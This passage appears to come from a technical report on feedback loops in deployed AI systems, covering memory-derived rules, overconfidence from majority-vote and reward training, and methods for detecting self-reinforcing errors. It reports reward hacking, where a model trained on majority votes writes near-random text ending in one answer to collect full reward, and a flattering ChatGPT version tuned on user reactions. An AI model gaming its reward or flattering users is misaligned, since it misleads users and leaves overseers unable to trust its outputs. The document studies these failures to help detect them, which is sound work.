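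Many agents also derive general rules from past runs. According to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), IBM is applying such a method in its agent platform CUGA, with conditions that state when each rule applies. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) warn that a wrong rule can return after someone deletes it, which they call error reproduction. The agent has stored the runs in which it followed the rule, and it may later derive the same rule from them again.

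They compared several kinds of memory in ten rounds of practice on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated. The table shows how often agents succeeded in new tasks, averaged over the three settings and three models:

| What the agent keeps | Success in new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Past runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Past runs only | 53.5% |
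| Past runs, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory helped on average, but keeping rules alongside the runs was worse than keeping the runs alone. However, Gemma 4, which did best without memory, gained from the rules in two of the three settings. The last row is the researchers' own method, in which the agent can write guidance from stored runs for the current task and discards that guidance afterwards.

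These results don't prove that error reproduction caused the difference. The researchers found that earlier rules were associated with later ones, which is consistent with that explanation, but a stored rule can also hurt performance because it doesn't fit the next task. Discarding the rules doesn't fully solve the problem, since the agent keeps the runs in which it followed a bad rule.

### Matching the remedy to the error

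For the benefits assistant, the best remedy depends on how the record became wrong. "12 weeks" was correct when the assistant stored it in December, so no check at that time could have rejected it. Deleting records by usefulness would remove it only if the judge marked the later conversations as failures, and employees who hadn't heard of the change would have thanked the assistant. A validity date tied to the policy page would retire the record on 1 January.

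Comparing the answer with the policy document before storing it would help here, but a validity date wouldn't, because the claim that unused vacation days carry over was never right. Deleting records based on their usefulness is better suited to those that no document can confirm or refute, such as an explanation that keeps confusing people about a rule, because the judge then only has to recognise a bad outcome.

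Once someone has found an error, links between records show what else to correct, though they don't reveal the error itself. The assistant can save a link whenever it uses one record to write another. If existing memories have no links, a program would have to infer the links from the text, which *PACMI* describes as an unsolved problem.

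## Why a repeated error becomes a confident one

Soon after the leave rule changes, the benefits assistant might give the outdated answer, "12 weeks", less than half the time. Several rounds later, it might give that answer almost every time, although nobody has supplied new evidence for it. This is separate from the growth in the error rate described earlier. Companies often use a model's confidence to decide which answers someone should check, so a confident error can go unchecked.

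### Three meanings of confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to measure how confident a model is:

- **Probability:** a language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.
- **Agreement:** researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer.
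- **Stated confidence:** the model writes a figure such as "90% sure". Words such as "definitely" or "I think" also express certainty, though less exactly.

An assistant's confidence in an answer can mean how often it gives that answer, how certain its wording sounds, or how probable its exact sentence is, and these can differ. One assistant might answer "12 weeks" in only 45 of 100 attempts but add "definitely" every time. Another might give the same figure in all 100 attempts but phrase it in dozens of ways, so that each exact sentence has a low probability.

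### Calibration and its measures

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

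Suppose two versions of an assistant give the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right, but the newer version is more confident:

| Answers | Accuracy | Confidence, old version | Confidence, new version | Gap, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harder ones | 60% | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| 50 easier ones | 80% | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| All 100 | 70% | 70% | 90% | 20 points |

The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20, though the assistant makes exactly the same mistakes as before.

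A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that was right 70% of the time and stated 70% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 0, but nobody could use its confidence to find the mistakes. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

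The average calibration error can also be low when the system is confidently wrong about a single topic. If one answer in 100 is a wrong "12 weeks" at 99% confidence, it adds at most about 0.01 to the calibration error.

### How training raises confidence without new evidence

Selecting a model's most common answer makes the next version more certain, while copying alone doesn't, as the odds model showed for k = 1. Suppose the benefits assistant answers "12 weeks" 60% of the time and "16 weeks" otherwise. The company samples eight answers to each question and keeps only the most common one, choosing at random in a tie. "12 weeks" will then make up 71% of the kept data, so the next version will start from 71% instead of 60%.

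*Mind the Gap* (2024) found signs of this concentration in models that learned from their own filtered solutions to school mathematics problems. Over successive rounds of training, the models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts. But they became less likely to solve it when given many attempts, because their answers had become less varied.

Reinforcement learning also pushes a model toward confident answers when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A right answer also earns the same reward whether the model hedged or sounded certain. Ma and colleagues show that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They argue that this extreme certainty carries over to similar questions, where the model's response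 may be wrong.

In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward raised its mean confidence on a separate competition test from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to justify the increase in confidence. Calibration error, counting only groups of answers where the model was overconfident, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

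Training on human preferences can favour assured wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from a benchmark for reward models and compared two copies of each, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response. The study didn't test human raters this way, so the bias may come from people's taste for assured answers or from how the reward models learned.

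The effect of this bias depended on whether the training prompts asked for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and measured its calibration on six tests, each with two styles of prompt. They write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but this model's calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. When they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, the error was higher than before training in 9 of the 12. On one test of common sense, the model trained with these requests was right 77% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.22, which means it stated nearly 100% confidence throughout.

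They also retrained the reward model to reward high scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones. This reduced the error on that test to 0.12 with almost no change in accuracy.

### From 45% to near certainty

Majority-vote training shows most clearly how a model can become certain without learning anything new. The model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct, even if fewer than half of the responses gave it. Each response that matches that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

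He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the effect of one round. If the leading answer has a share p of the model's responses, then

p_next = m·p / (m·p + 1 − p), where m = e^(1/β).

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. The formula has the same form as the odds model, but m always favours the leading answer, even if no judge prefers it for any other reason.

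Suppose the assistant answers "12 weeks" 45% of the time, "16 weeks" 35% and "14 weeks" 20%. With m = 2, the odds of "12 weeks" double each round:

| Round | "12 weeks" | "16 weeks" | "14 weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

The formula describes training to completion on one fixed vote, but a single training step moves only part of the way. He and colleagues proved that the leading answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and each update increases its share.

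Collecting more votes makes the wrong answer win more consistently. With 64 responses, "12 weeks" would win the first vote about four times in five, and "16 weeks" would win most of the others. With 1,000 responses, "12 weeks" would win almost every time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more samples make the vote more consistent but can't correct a model that favors the wrong answer.

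The same arithmetic also applies to correct answers. If "16 weeks", the correct figure, had started at 45%, ten rounds would have raised its probability to almost 100%.

### Large gains from majority votes

A model's most common answer is often correct, and training on it then works very well. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used what they called test-time reinforcement learning to train models on test questions without the answers. For each question, they collected 64 responses, took a majority vote and trained on 32 of them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) measured an average gain of 20.4 percentage points from majority-vote training across seven models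 and five benchmarks.

The gains on AIME are surprising because the first votes picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems. But 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. When a wrong answer won the vote, most of the other responses were also wrong and correctly received a reward of 0.

An outdated fact doesn't have this protection because the wrong answers agree. In the example above, the vote wrongly rewards "12 weeks" and wrongly withholds the reward from "16 weeks". Only the 20% of responses that say "14 weeks" are scored correctly.

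### When the votes stop tracking the truth

Longer training can destroy the early gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority-vote training with training on the correct answers, using the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On two collections of problems, the two methods worked about equally well. On a harder collection of 17,398 problems, majority-vote training raised accuracy on separate tests for roughly 400 to 600 steps, after which accuracy collapsed and the reward suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Its answers therefore always matched the majority vote and earned the full reward.

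The collapse doesn't always look so odd. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the reasoning could remain largely orderly while the model consistently ended with a wrong answer, which a reader skimming the reasoning might not notice.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse: stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers (1% of the collection was enough), taking all the votes from the original model before training began, and using only the easiest third of the problems. Fixed votes can stop the model from drifting towards the same answer for every problem, but if the original vote was "12 weeks", the training will still reward "12 weeks".

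He et al. tested whether more careful engineering could remove the problem. They compared five rewards based on a small model's own votes or certainty and tried many settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In another experiment, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for being certain. In 22 cases it became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

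The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. He et al. then chose 32 problems on which almost all the first votes were wrong. The votes on those problems stayed wrong, yet the model improved on two other tests. A company that looked only at the overall score could therefore see real progress and miss particular errors that had become permanent.

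Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such hidden losses by following each problem through majority-vote training. Across the models and tests in their main analysis, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of problems at the start. They got worse at 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%. Most of the improvement came from answering more consistently on problems the models could already solve.

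The losses depended heavily on the model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 53.8% of the problems in one test, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. Qwen3-4B, which was stronger from the start, got worse at only 0.8% of the problems in the same test.

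Lin and colleagues reduced the damage by giving weaker rewards while the winning answer was still changing, protecting common minority answers, and skipping some updates once a disputed answer had settled. These changes cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method doesn't need to be given the correct answers, but if a wrong answer leads from the start, it can only slow that answer's takeover.

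Confidence can also rise above accuracy without retraining. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two models repeatedly criticise and revise their answers to multiple-choice questions. Overall, calibration error tended to rise with each round. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction improved the calibration of the weaker model but not the stronger one.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

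A training program can reward honest doubt if it knows which answers are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting and other kinds of prediction.

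Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average, stating 90% scores 0.45, and stating 100% scores 0.40, so the model does best by stating the true chance. In general, stating the true chance p scores an average of p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic penalty, another common penalty for misplaced confidence, doesn't work this way. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

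Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then measured calibration on similar questions and on six other tests:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
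|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model was 63% accurate on the trained task, and its calibration error was 0.37. That error equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated almost complete confidence in every answer. The error fell from 0.53 only because more answers were right. On the other tests, where accuracy barely changed, the same certainty made calibration worse.

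Later researchers disagree about whether better calibration lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that Damani and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on mathematics problems compared with a plain right-or-wrong reward. They proved that, for an overconfident model, updates that increase accuracy can conflict with those that correct confidence. Their own method applies one reward to the solution text and another to the stated confidence. Across five mathematics tests, it reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of the plain reward.

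*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and programming. Its method measures the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a figure the model writes. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, but uses confidence stated both during the reasoning and after the answer. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce overconfidence, though a developer has to train against it.

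All these methods need a reliable source of right answers. If the company counts an employee's acceptance as proof that an answer is right, and nine in ten employees accept "12 weeks", the reward for that answer is highest when the assistant states 90% confidence in it.

### Evidence from products and from the laboratory

The experiments on confidence in this section trained or prompted open models, mostly small ones, on questions with known answers. Evidence from deployed products covers other parts of the process:

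| Link | Where researchers have observed it |
|---|---|
| Users' reactions, used as a reward, change what a live model writes | Deployed product: Meta's experiment with Love reactions |
| Models trained on human preferences are overconfident | Laboratory tests of open models; Leng and colleagues also cite 2023 work by OpenAI |
| A right-or-wrong reward raises confidence more than accuracy justifies | Laboratory |
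| Majority-vote training makes a wrong leading answer nearly certain | Laboratory |
| A product becomes more confident in one old error from round to round | These studies did not measure it |

The last link is a prediction based on the others. It is most plausible where a company selects training answers by agreement or by the model's own certainty, and less plausible where the company uses independent checks to select them.

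### How a confident error escapes checks

Suppose a company sends every answer with less than 80% confidence to a human reviewer. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the reviewer gets the old version's 50 harder answers, which include 20 of its 30 mistakes. The new version makes the same 30 mistakes but has at least 85% confidence in every answer, so the reviewer sees none of them.

The company could fix this by raising the threshold to 90%, because the harder answers still have lower confidence than the easier ones. Lowering all the model's confidence figures would also help. Neither works once the model has become more confident in an error than in most right answers. If the assistant is 99.9% confident in "12 weeks", a threshold high enough to catch it would send almost every answer to the reviewer.

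Routing can fail in the same way. Many systems let a small, cheap model answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person. The parental-leave question would stay with the small model, even if the stronger one would have looked up the new policy, so the log would contain no better answer to learn from.

The most harmful case is a filter that keeps an answer for training only if at least 90% of the model's attempts agree with it. In the majority-vote example, "12 weeks" starts with 45% agreement, so the filter rejects it, but after four rounds it has 93% and the filter keeps it. The assistant still answers "16 weeks" in about one attempt in 22, but the filter now discards that answer as an outlier.

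## How to detect that the cycle is reinforcing errors

A product's usual scores can rise while an old error spreads. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, showed how this happens in a simulated service that estimates house prices. Buyers and sellers saw each estimate, and a set share of them agreed on a price close to it. Those prices then replaced the oldest records in the data for the next model.

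In each round, Khritankov held out a quarter of the current data from training and tested the model on it. The score was R², the share of the variation in prices that a model explains, where 1 is perfect. When most users followed the estimates closely, R² rose towards 1. It rose because the prices in the test had moved towards the model's estimates, not because the model had learned anything new about houses. A simple linear model also overtook a more flexible one that had scored higher at first, so the test no longer showed which method was better at valuing houses.

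Test data taken from the same log as the training data has the same gaps, so keeping the two separate doesn't solve this problem. Nie and colleagues keep them completely separate for Meta's AI characters. That stops a model from scoring well by memorising its training examples, but both sets still come from the same product.

Suppose the benefits company builds a test from 100 logged questions about parental leave and counts the answer that employees approved as correct. If 60 of those answers are "12 weeks", a version that always gives this outdated figure scores 60%, while a version that always gives the current figure, "16 weeks", scores 40%. A live A/B test has a similar weakness if it counts the same user reactions used as a training reward, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025.

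### Signs that a loop is possible

Khritankov suggests that a team first ask where its data come from. A feedback loop is possible if the data come from people who rely on the system's output, or from surroundings that those people influence. In the simulation, the risk was highest when more than half of users followed the model's estimates and their prices varied around those estimates by less than the model's error.

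Khritankov proposes checking a running system with a simple baseline model whose learning method never changes. If the baseline keeps scoring better on new data, the data may be drifting towards the system's own output. The baseline might also improve because users have started asking easier questions, so a rising score is worth investigating but doesn't prove there is a loop. Khritankov did not test the proposal on a real product.

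In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) studied how the gaps between predictions and outcomes change over many rounds. The gaps can shrink towards zero, which they call a positive feedback loop, or spread out without limit, which they call error amplification. A team can track this by measuring the share of outcomes that fall within a small fixed distance of the prediction. Experiments on two synthetic datasets agreed with the theory. In *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, Khritankov (2023) also estimated how far such a loop shifts the data.

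However, the gaps also shrink when a model truly improves. To tell the two apart, a team needs evidence from outside the loop.

### Reference sets with dates

A reference set is a collection of test questions whose answers someone has checked independently of the cycle. To detect outdated answers, each entry should include the current answer, the previous one, the date of the change and the document that proves it. The team asks every new version of the system the same questions and counts outdated answers separately from other mistakes.

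The results might look like this for 40 company rules that have changed:

| Version | Current answer | Old answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| 3 | 73% | 21% | 6% |

Old answers have almost doubled, while accuracy has risen in every round entirely because the system makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. Anyone tracking only accuracy would miss the increase in old answers. The odds of an old answer against a current one rose by 38% in the first round and 22% in the second, which gives estimates of 1.38 and 1.22 for k in the odds model.

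The set should also include questions about rules that haven't changed, to show whether the problem is limited to changed facts. A few questions about the past, such as how long the leave was last year, help catch a version that has only learned to say "16 weeks" every time.

The team should report calibration error for each topic, because the average can hide a confident error on one topic. With only ten questions on a topic, the per-topic figure is unreliable, and it may be more useful to track whether the average confidence of the old answers rises from version to version.

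Many wordings of the same question add less information than they seem to. If a team writes 400 questions about ten changed rules, the answers about each rule will tend to be right or wrong together, so the test is closer to ten independent observations than to 400.

A reference set can only reveal changes that somebody has noticed, and it can go out of date. If nobody had updated the leave entry, a version that switched from "12 weeks" to "16 weeks" would score worse, so each answer needs an expiry or review date. The questions must also stay out of the product's logs so that they don't become training data.

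### Random audits of the whole log

Reviewers can audit a random sample of logged answers by comparing them with current documents. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to cover in a reference set. The sample must include unrated answers, failed attempts and cases the filter discarded. At Cursor, for example, an audit of discarded examples could have shown that Composer was making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

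If reviewers check 300 random answers and find no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would be error-free only about 5% of the time.

A random audit of 300 answers provides very little information about a rare topic. If parental leave accounts for 0.5% of questions, the sample will include only one or two answers about it on average, and about 22% of such samples will include none. Even if 80% of the answers about parental leave are wrong, there is a 30% chance that the audit finds none of those errors.

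The company can use the same 300 checks to review 30 answers on each of ten topics. If 20% of the answers on a topic are wrong, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include at least one of them. The company can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each topic's result by its share of traffic. Even if all 30 answers on a topic are correct, the error rate for that topic could plausibly be as high as about 10%.

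An audit can also show whether the filter keeps wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. Reviewers take one sample from the kept data and one from the discarded cases on the same topic. If the kept data contain a higher share of wrong answers, k is above 1. In the earlier example with 1,000 leave questions, the filter kept 520 answers and discarded 480. Reviewers would find about 23 wrong answers per 100 kept and 17 per 100 discarded, which gives a k of about 1.2.

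With 100 answers from each group, the 95% interval for k would run from roughly 0.9 to 1.6, so the team couldn't tell whether the error was growing or shrinking. A sample of 1,000 answers from each group would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 1.3.

Programs can make some of these comparisons on every example. Nie and colleagues count features such as emojis, response length and phrases like "I feel like" in accepted and rejected responses, then count them again after each stage of training to see which stage introduced a change. The benefits company could count "12 weeks" in the same way. But a program counts only the features that someone has specified.

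### What response rates and random surveys add

Differences in response rates between topics can indicate skewed feedback before anyone audits an answer. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest dividing the highest topic's response rate by the lowest's. In the earlier example of leave and other topics, the ratio is 10. Even when the ratio is 1, satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic may respond at different rates.

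They also propose automatic alarms for a change in the mix of topics or in a topic's estimated quality, and for a growing share of conversations that fit no known topic. They haven't tested how often these alarms would be right. Another suggestion is to flag a topic when its estimated quality is below 70% and the 95% interval is less than 10 points wide. If the true quality were 60%, an interval that narrow would take about 370 ratings from that topic alone, so a rare topic such as parental leave might never trigger the flag.

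The company can also choose conversations at random and ask those users for a rating. Suppose 40% of them respond, and 80% of the responses are positive. Then 32% of the sample is known to be satisfied and 8% dissatisfied, so true satisfaction is between 32% and 92%. That range is still wide, but narrower than the 0.8% to 98% from voluntary ratings in the earlier example. A second request to those who didn't respond would narrow the range further.

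A survey like this still measures what users believe. Auditors can hold the same outdated beliefs, so they need the current policy page in front of them.

### Version 12 of Meta's characters

A disagreement between two measures can reveal a problem that neither would show alone. The best-documented case is version 12 of Meta's AI characters. Version 11 had been a success, raising engagement breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Before releasing a new version, Nie and colleagues routinely use a reward model to compare its responses with the previous version's. They test both on conversations from real users and on internal ones, in which staff and contractors try out the characters.

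In reward-model comparisons, successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65% on user traffic. Version 12 scored 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed (+0.05%). The comparisons normally come before a release, so the unusual scores were probably available as a warning before the A/B test.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards responses to which the reward model gave high but unreliable scores. They then adopted a limit of 65%, and consider about 60% ideal. Elsewhere, in discussing the use of predicted user reactions, they give a limit of 70%.

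The recovery in versions 13 to 15 is encouraging, but the stricter limit is based on one failure. The team also changed the annotators' instructions and the training data after version 12, so the limit may not have caused the recovery. A much better version could also exceed 65%, so exceeding the limit is a reason to look more closely but doesn't show whether the version is good or bad.

A second measure is a useful check on the first only if the two can fail independently. Meta's models for predicting whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed closely with its main reward model. In a small study, their scores also rose from version 7 to version 12, which failed. A team that took this agreement as confirmation would have been more confident in version 12.

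At OpenAI, favourable numbers disagreed with the impressions of expert testers. After withdrawing the flattering version of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that it needed to be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. For the benefits assistant, it would be useful to compare the approval rate with the share of answers that match the current policy page. If approval stays at 83% while matches fall from 80% to 60%, employees are probably approving answers they can't check.

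### Keeping an old version for comparison

A holdout is a group of users, some traffic or a version of the model that the company keeps out of the cycle. Most A/B tests compare a new version only with the one before it, which makes slow changes hard to see.

In the odds model with k = 1.2, one round raises the error rate from 20% to 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would have to check about 2,800 answers from each version. After ten rounds the error rate is 61%, and about 20 answers from each version would be enough to distinguish the newest from the original.

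In Meta's results, engagement grew over eight releases, but Nie and colleagues note that the model updates didn't cause all of the growth. Keeping a group of users on version 8 as a fixed comparison would have helped separate the effect of the updates from other changes in the product.

The company must keep the holdout separate from the new version. If the frozen version reads from a memory that the new version writes to, new errors can reach both. The company also has to keep holdout users' conversations out of the training data. These users miss real improvements for as long as the comparison lasts. A company can avoid this by running the frozen version only on stored questions, but then it doesn't learn how people would have reacted.

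A frozen version also has outdated facts. If both versions answer "12 weeks" equally often, the holdout shows that the flywheel hasn't made the error worse, but the answer could still be wrong.

### Adding small random changes

A company can test for feedback by changing some outputs at random and checking whether later outputs change in response. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) develops this method for systems that predict numbers. Its example is a search engine that identifies news pages partly by how many people click on them. If the engine displays these pages more prominently, they get more clicks, and the next prediction rises.

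Today's and tomorrow's predictions will be similar even without feedback, so a correlation between them doesn't show that feedback exists. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number ν to each prediction before the system uses it. Because ν is random, it is unrelated to anything else that affects tomorrow's predictions. If those predictions are higher where ν was higher, the system must be influencing its own input.

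In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β. The estimate is

β = covariance(tomorrow's prediction, ν) / variance(ν).

The estimate's standard error is about s/(σ√n), where s is the natural variation in tomorrow's predictions, σ is the size of the added noise and n is the number of cases. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.006. If the company halves the noise, it needs four times as many cases for the same precision. It can lower the standard error by reducing s, which it does by first accounting for the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's prediction explains.

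Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 historical records from a search engine's classifier rather than on a live loop. They trained the classifier on half the records and added artificial feedback to the other half, following about six rules. The noise was small, typically moving a 50% prediction to about 52.5%. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although the fit wasn't perfect.

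*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) uses stronger interventions. Ordinary methods for detecting changes in data can't show whether the system or something else caused them. The paper's method divides incoming cases into groups and assigns each group a fixed prediction, regardless of the model's output. After a set number of cases, it switches the predictions. If a group grows when it receives one prediction and shrinks when it receives the other, the predictions are probably affecting who or what appears next.

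In simulations, longer periods between switches made feedback easier to detect. When there was no feedback, the method still reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but the rate can be far above the 1% significance level they set for each test.

Detection also became harder when the deployed model handled more of the cases. When the model itself caused feedback, the detection rate dropped noticeably once the model handled 25% of cases. The method stopped working after the loop had settled, because the data were no longer changing, so a company would have to run it early. The company would also have to give some users predictions that it had no reason to believe.

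Neither method transfers directly to a chatbot. Its answers are text, so the benefits company can't add a small number to them, and it shouldn't tell randomly chosen employees "12 weeks" as a test. It could instead vary something harmless, such as whether the assistant shows the date of the policy page. If employees who see the date correct outdated answers more often, the usual lack of complaints is weak evidence that the assistant's answers are accurate.

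### Estimating other choices from the log

Random choices also let a company use data from one version of the system to estimate how a different version would have performed. This is called off-policy estimation. *Agentic Routing* proposes it for choosing among language models, so its log has to include unusual choices and the probability of each choice.

Suppose the benefits assistant can answer from a stored case or from the current policy page. It picks the stored case 95% of the time and the page 5% of the time. The company wants to know how often the assistant would be right if it always used the page. The estimate is

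(1/n) × Σ (probability under the new rule / probability under the old rule) × result,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is inverse-probability weighting with known probabilities. Out of 10,000 questions, the assistant used the page for 500 and was right 450 times. Each of those cases counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, so the estimate is 450 × 20 / 10,000 = 90%.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The standard error would be 0.3 points if the assistant had used the page for all 10,000 questions, and about 9 points if it had a 1% chance of using the page.

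A doubly robust estimate is usually more precise. It starts with a prediction of how well the page would do, then uses the weighted results only to correct that prediction. It is right on average if either the prediction or the recorded probabilities are correct. In this example, a good prediction would reduce the standard error from 4 points to about 1.3.

Long tasks make the problem much worse. If the new rule twice in a row makes a choice that the logged system makes only 5% of the time, only one logged run in 400 will match it, and that run counts 400 times. The same happens with whole sentences, because each exact wording has a tiny probability. Randomising a few clear choices, such as which source to use, is therefore more practical than reweighting complete answers.

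When an unusual choice turns out badly, a user gets a worse answer. Suppose the page is right 60% of the time on questions about individual cases, and stored cases are right 80% of the time. Using the page for 500 of 10,000 such questions would produce about 100 extra wrong answers. *Agentic Routing* proposes concentrating these trials where the system is uncertain, and replaying some tasks with other models outside the live product. Users never see the replayed answers, so replay can't harm them, but it also doesn't reveal how they would have reacted.

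Weighting can't help with a choice that the old version never made, just as it can't help with defendants whom judges never release. It also relies on whatever the company counts as success, including a thumbs-up for "12 weeks".

### Retraining without the product's logs

The most direct way to find out whether the cycle causes an error is to train two models that differ only in their data. One is trained with the logs kept from deployment, and the other with independent examples in their place. Both start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. The team then tests both on the dated reference set and repeats the runs with different random seeds to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

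Both models must start from weights that predate the flywheel. If they start from last month's version, both may already have learned the old answer, and the comparison will show only what the latest round added. Meta's process begins with the original Llama 3.1 model, which would make such a test easier, but the second model's data would still have to exclude responses that earlier versions generated.

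Meta's comparison of newer and older prompts, described earlier, comes closest to this test. But both models trained on product data, so the comparison measured the benefit of fresh prompts, not the effect of the flywheel as a whole.

Retraining tests only the model's weights, not the documents and stored cases that can also supply the old answer. The company can separate these routes by testing each model twice, once with all the old records and once with only the current policy page. The results might look like this:

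| Training data | "12 weeks" with old records available | "12 weeks" with only the current page |
|---|---|---|
| With flywheel logs | 80% | 35% |
| Without flywheel logs | 50% | 5% |

Here the old records add 45 percentage points to the error rate and the logs add 30, so removing only one source would leave a serious problem.

The same comparison also measures what the flywheel does well. If the model without logs answers fewer questions correctly on other topics, the company should repair the data instead of abandoning it. A further run could exclude only the conversations about leave, or only the answers chosen by user ratings.

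Each comparison requires an extra training run, which can be expensive for a large model. A smaller model costs less to train but may respond differently to the same data. One round may also be too short to show a slow effect.

### Matching symptoms to causes

The three mechanisms leave different traces, though several can operate at once:

| Check | Outdated data | Skewed feedback | Success-only logs |
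|---|---|---|---|
| Dated reference set | Most errors are old answers to questions about changed facts | Errors favour answers that people like or can't check, even where nothing has changed | Errors are concentrated in hard or rare questions |
| Random audit | Recent wrong answers rely on old pages, or repeat earlier answers | Kept answers are wrong more often than discarded ones on the same topic | Discarded cases hold most of the hard questions and corrections |
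| Comparison of two measures | Answers stop matching current documents after a known date | Approval rises while checked accuracy stays level or falls | Success in the log rises while success in a random sample doesn't |
| Retraining or removal | Correcting old records and their copies helps most | Removing user ratings from selection helps most | Adding solved hard cases and labelled failures helps most |

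The parental-leave assistant shows signs of all three. Suppose it now answers "12 weeks" to 800 of 1,000 questions. On the reference set, it gives no other wrong figure and still answers well about rules that haven't changed. This suggests that the error came from outdated data.

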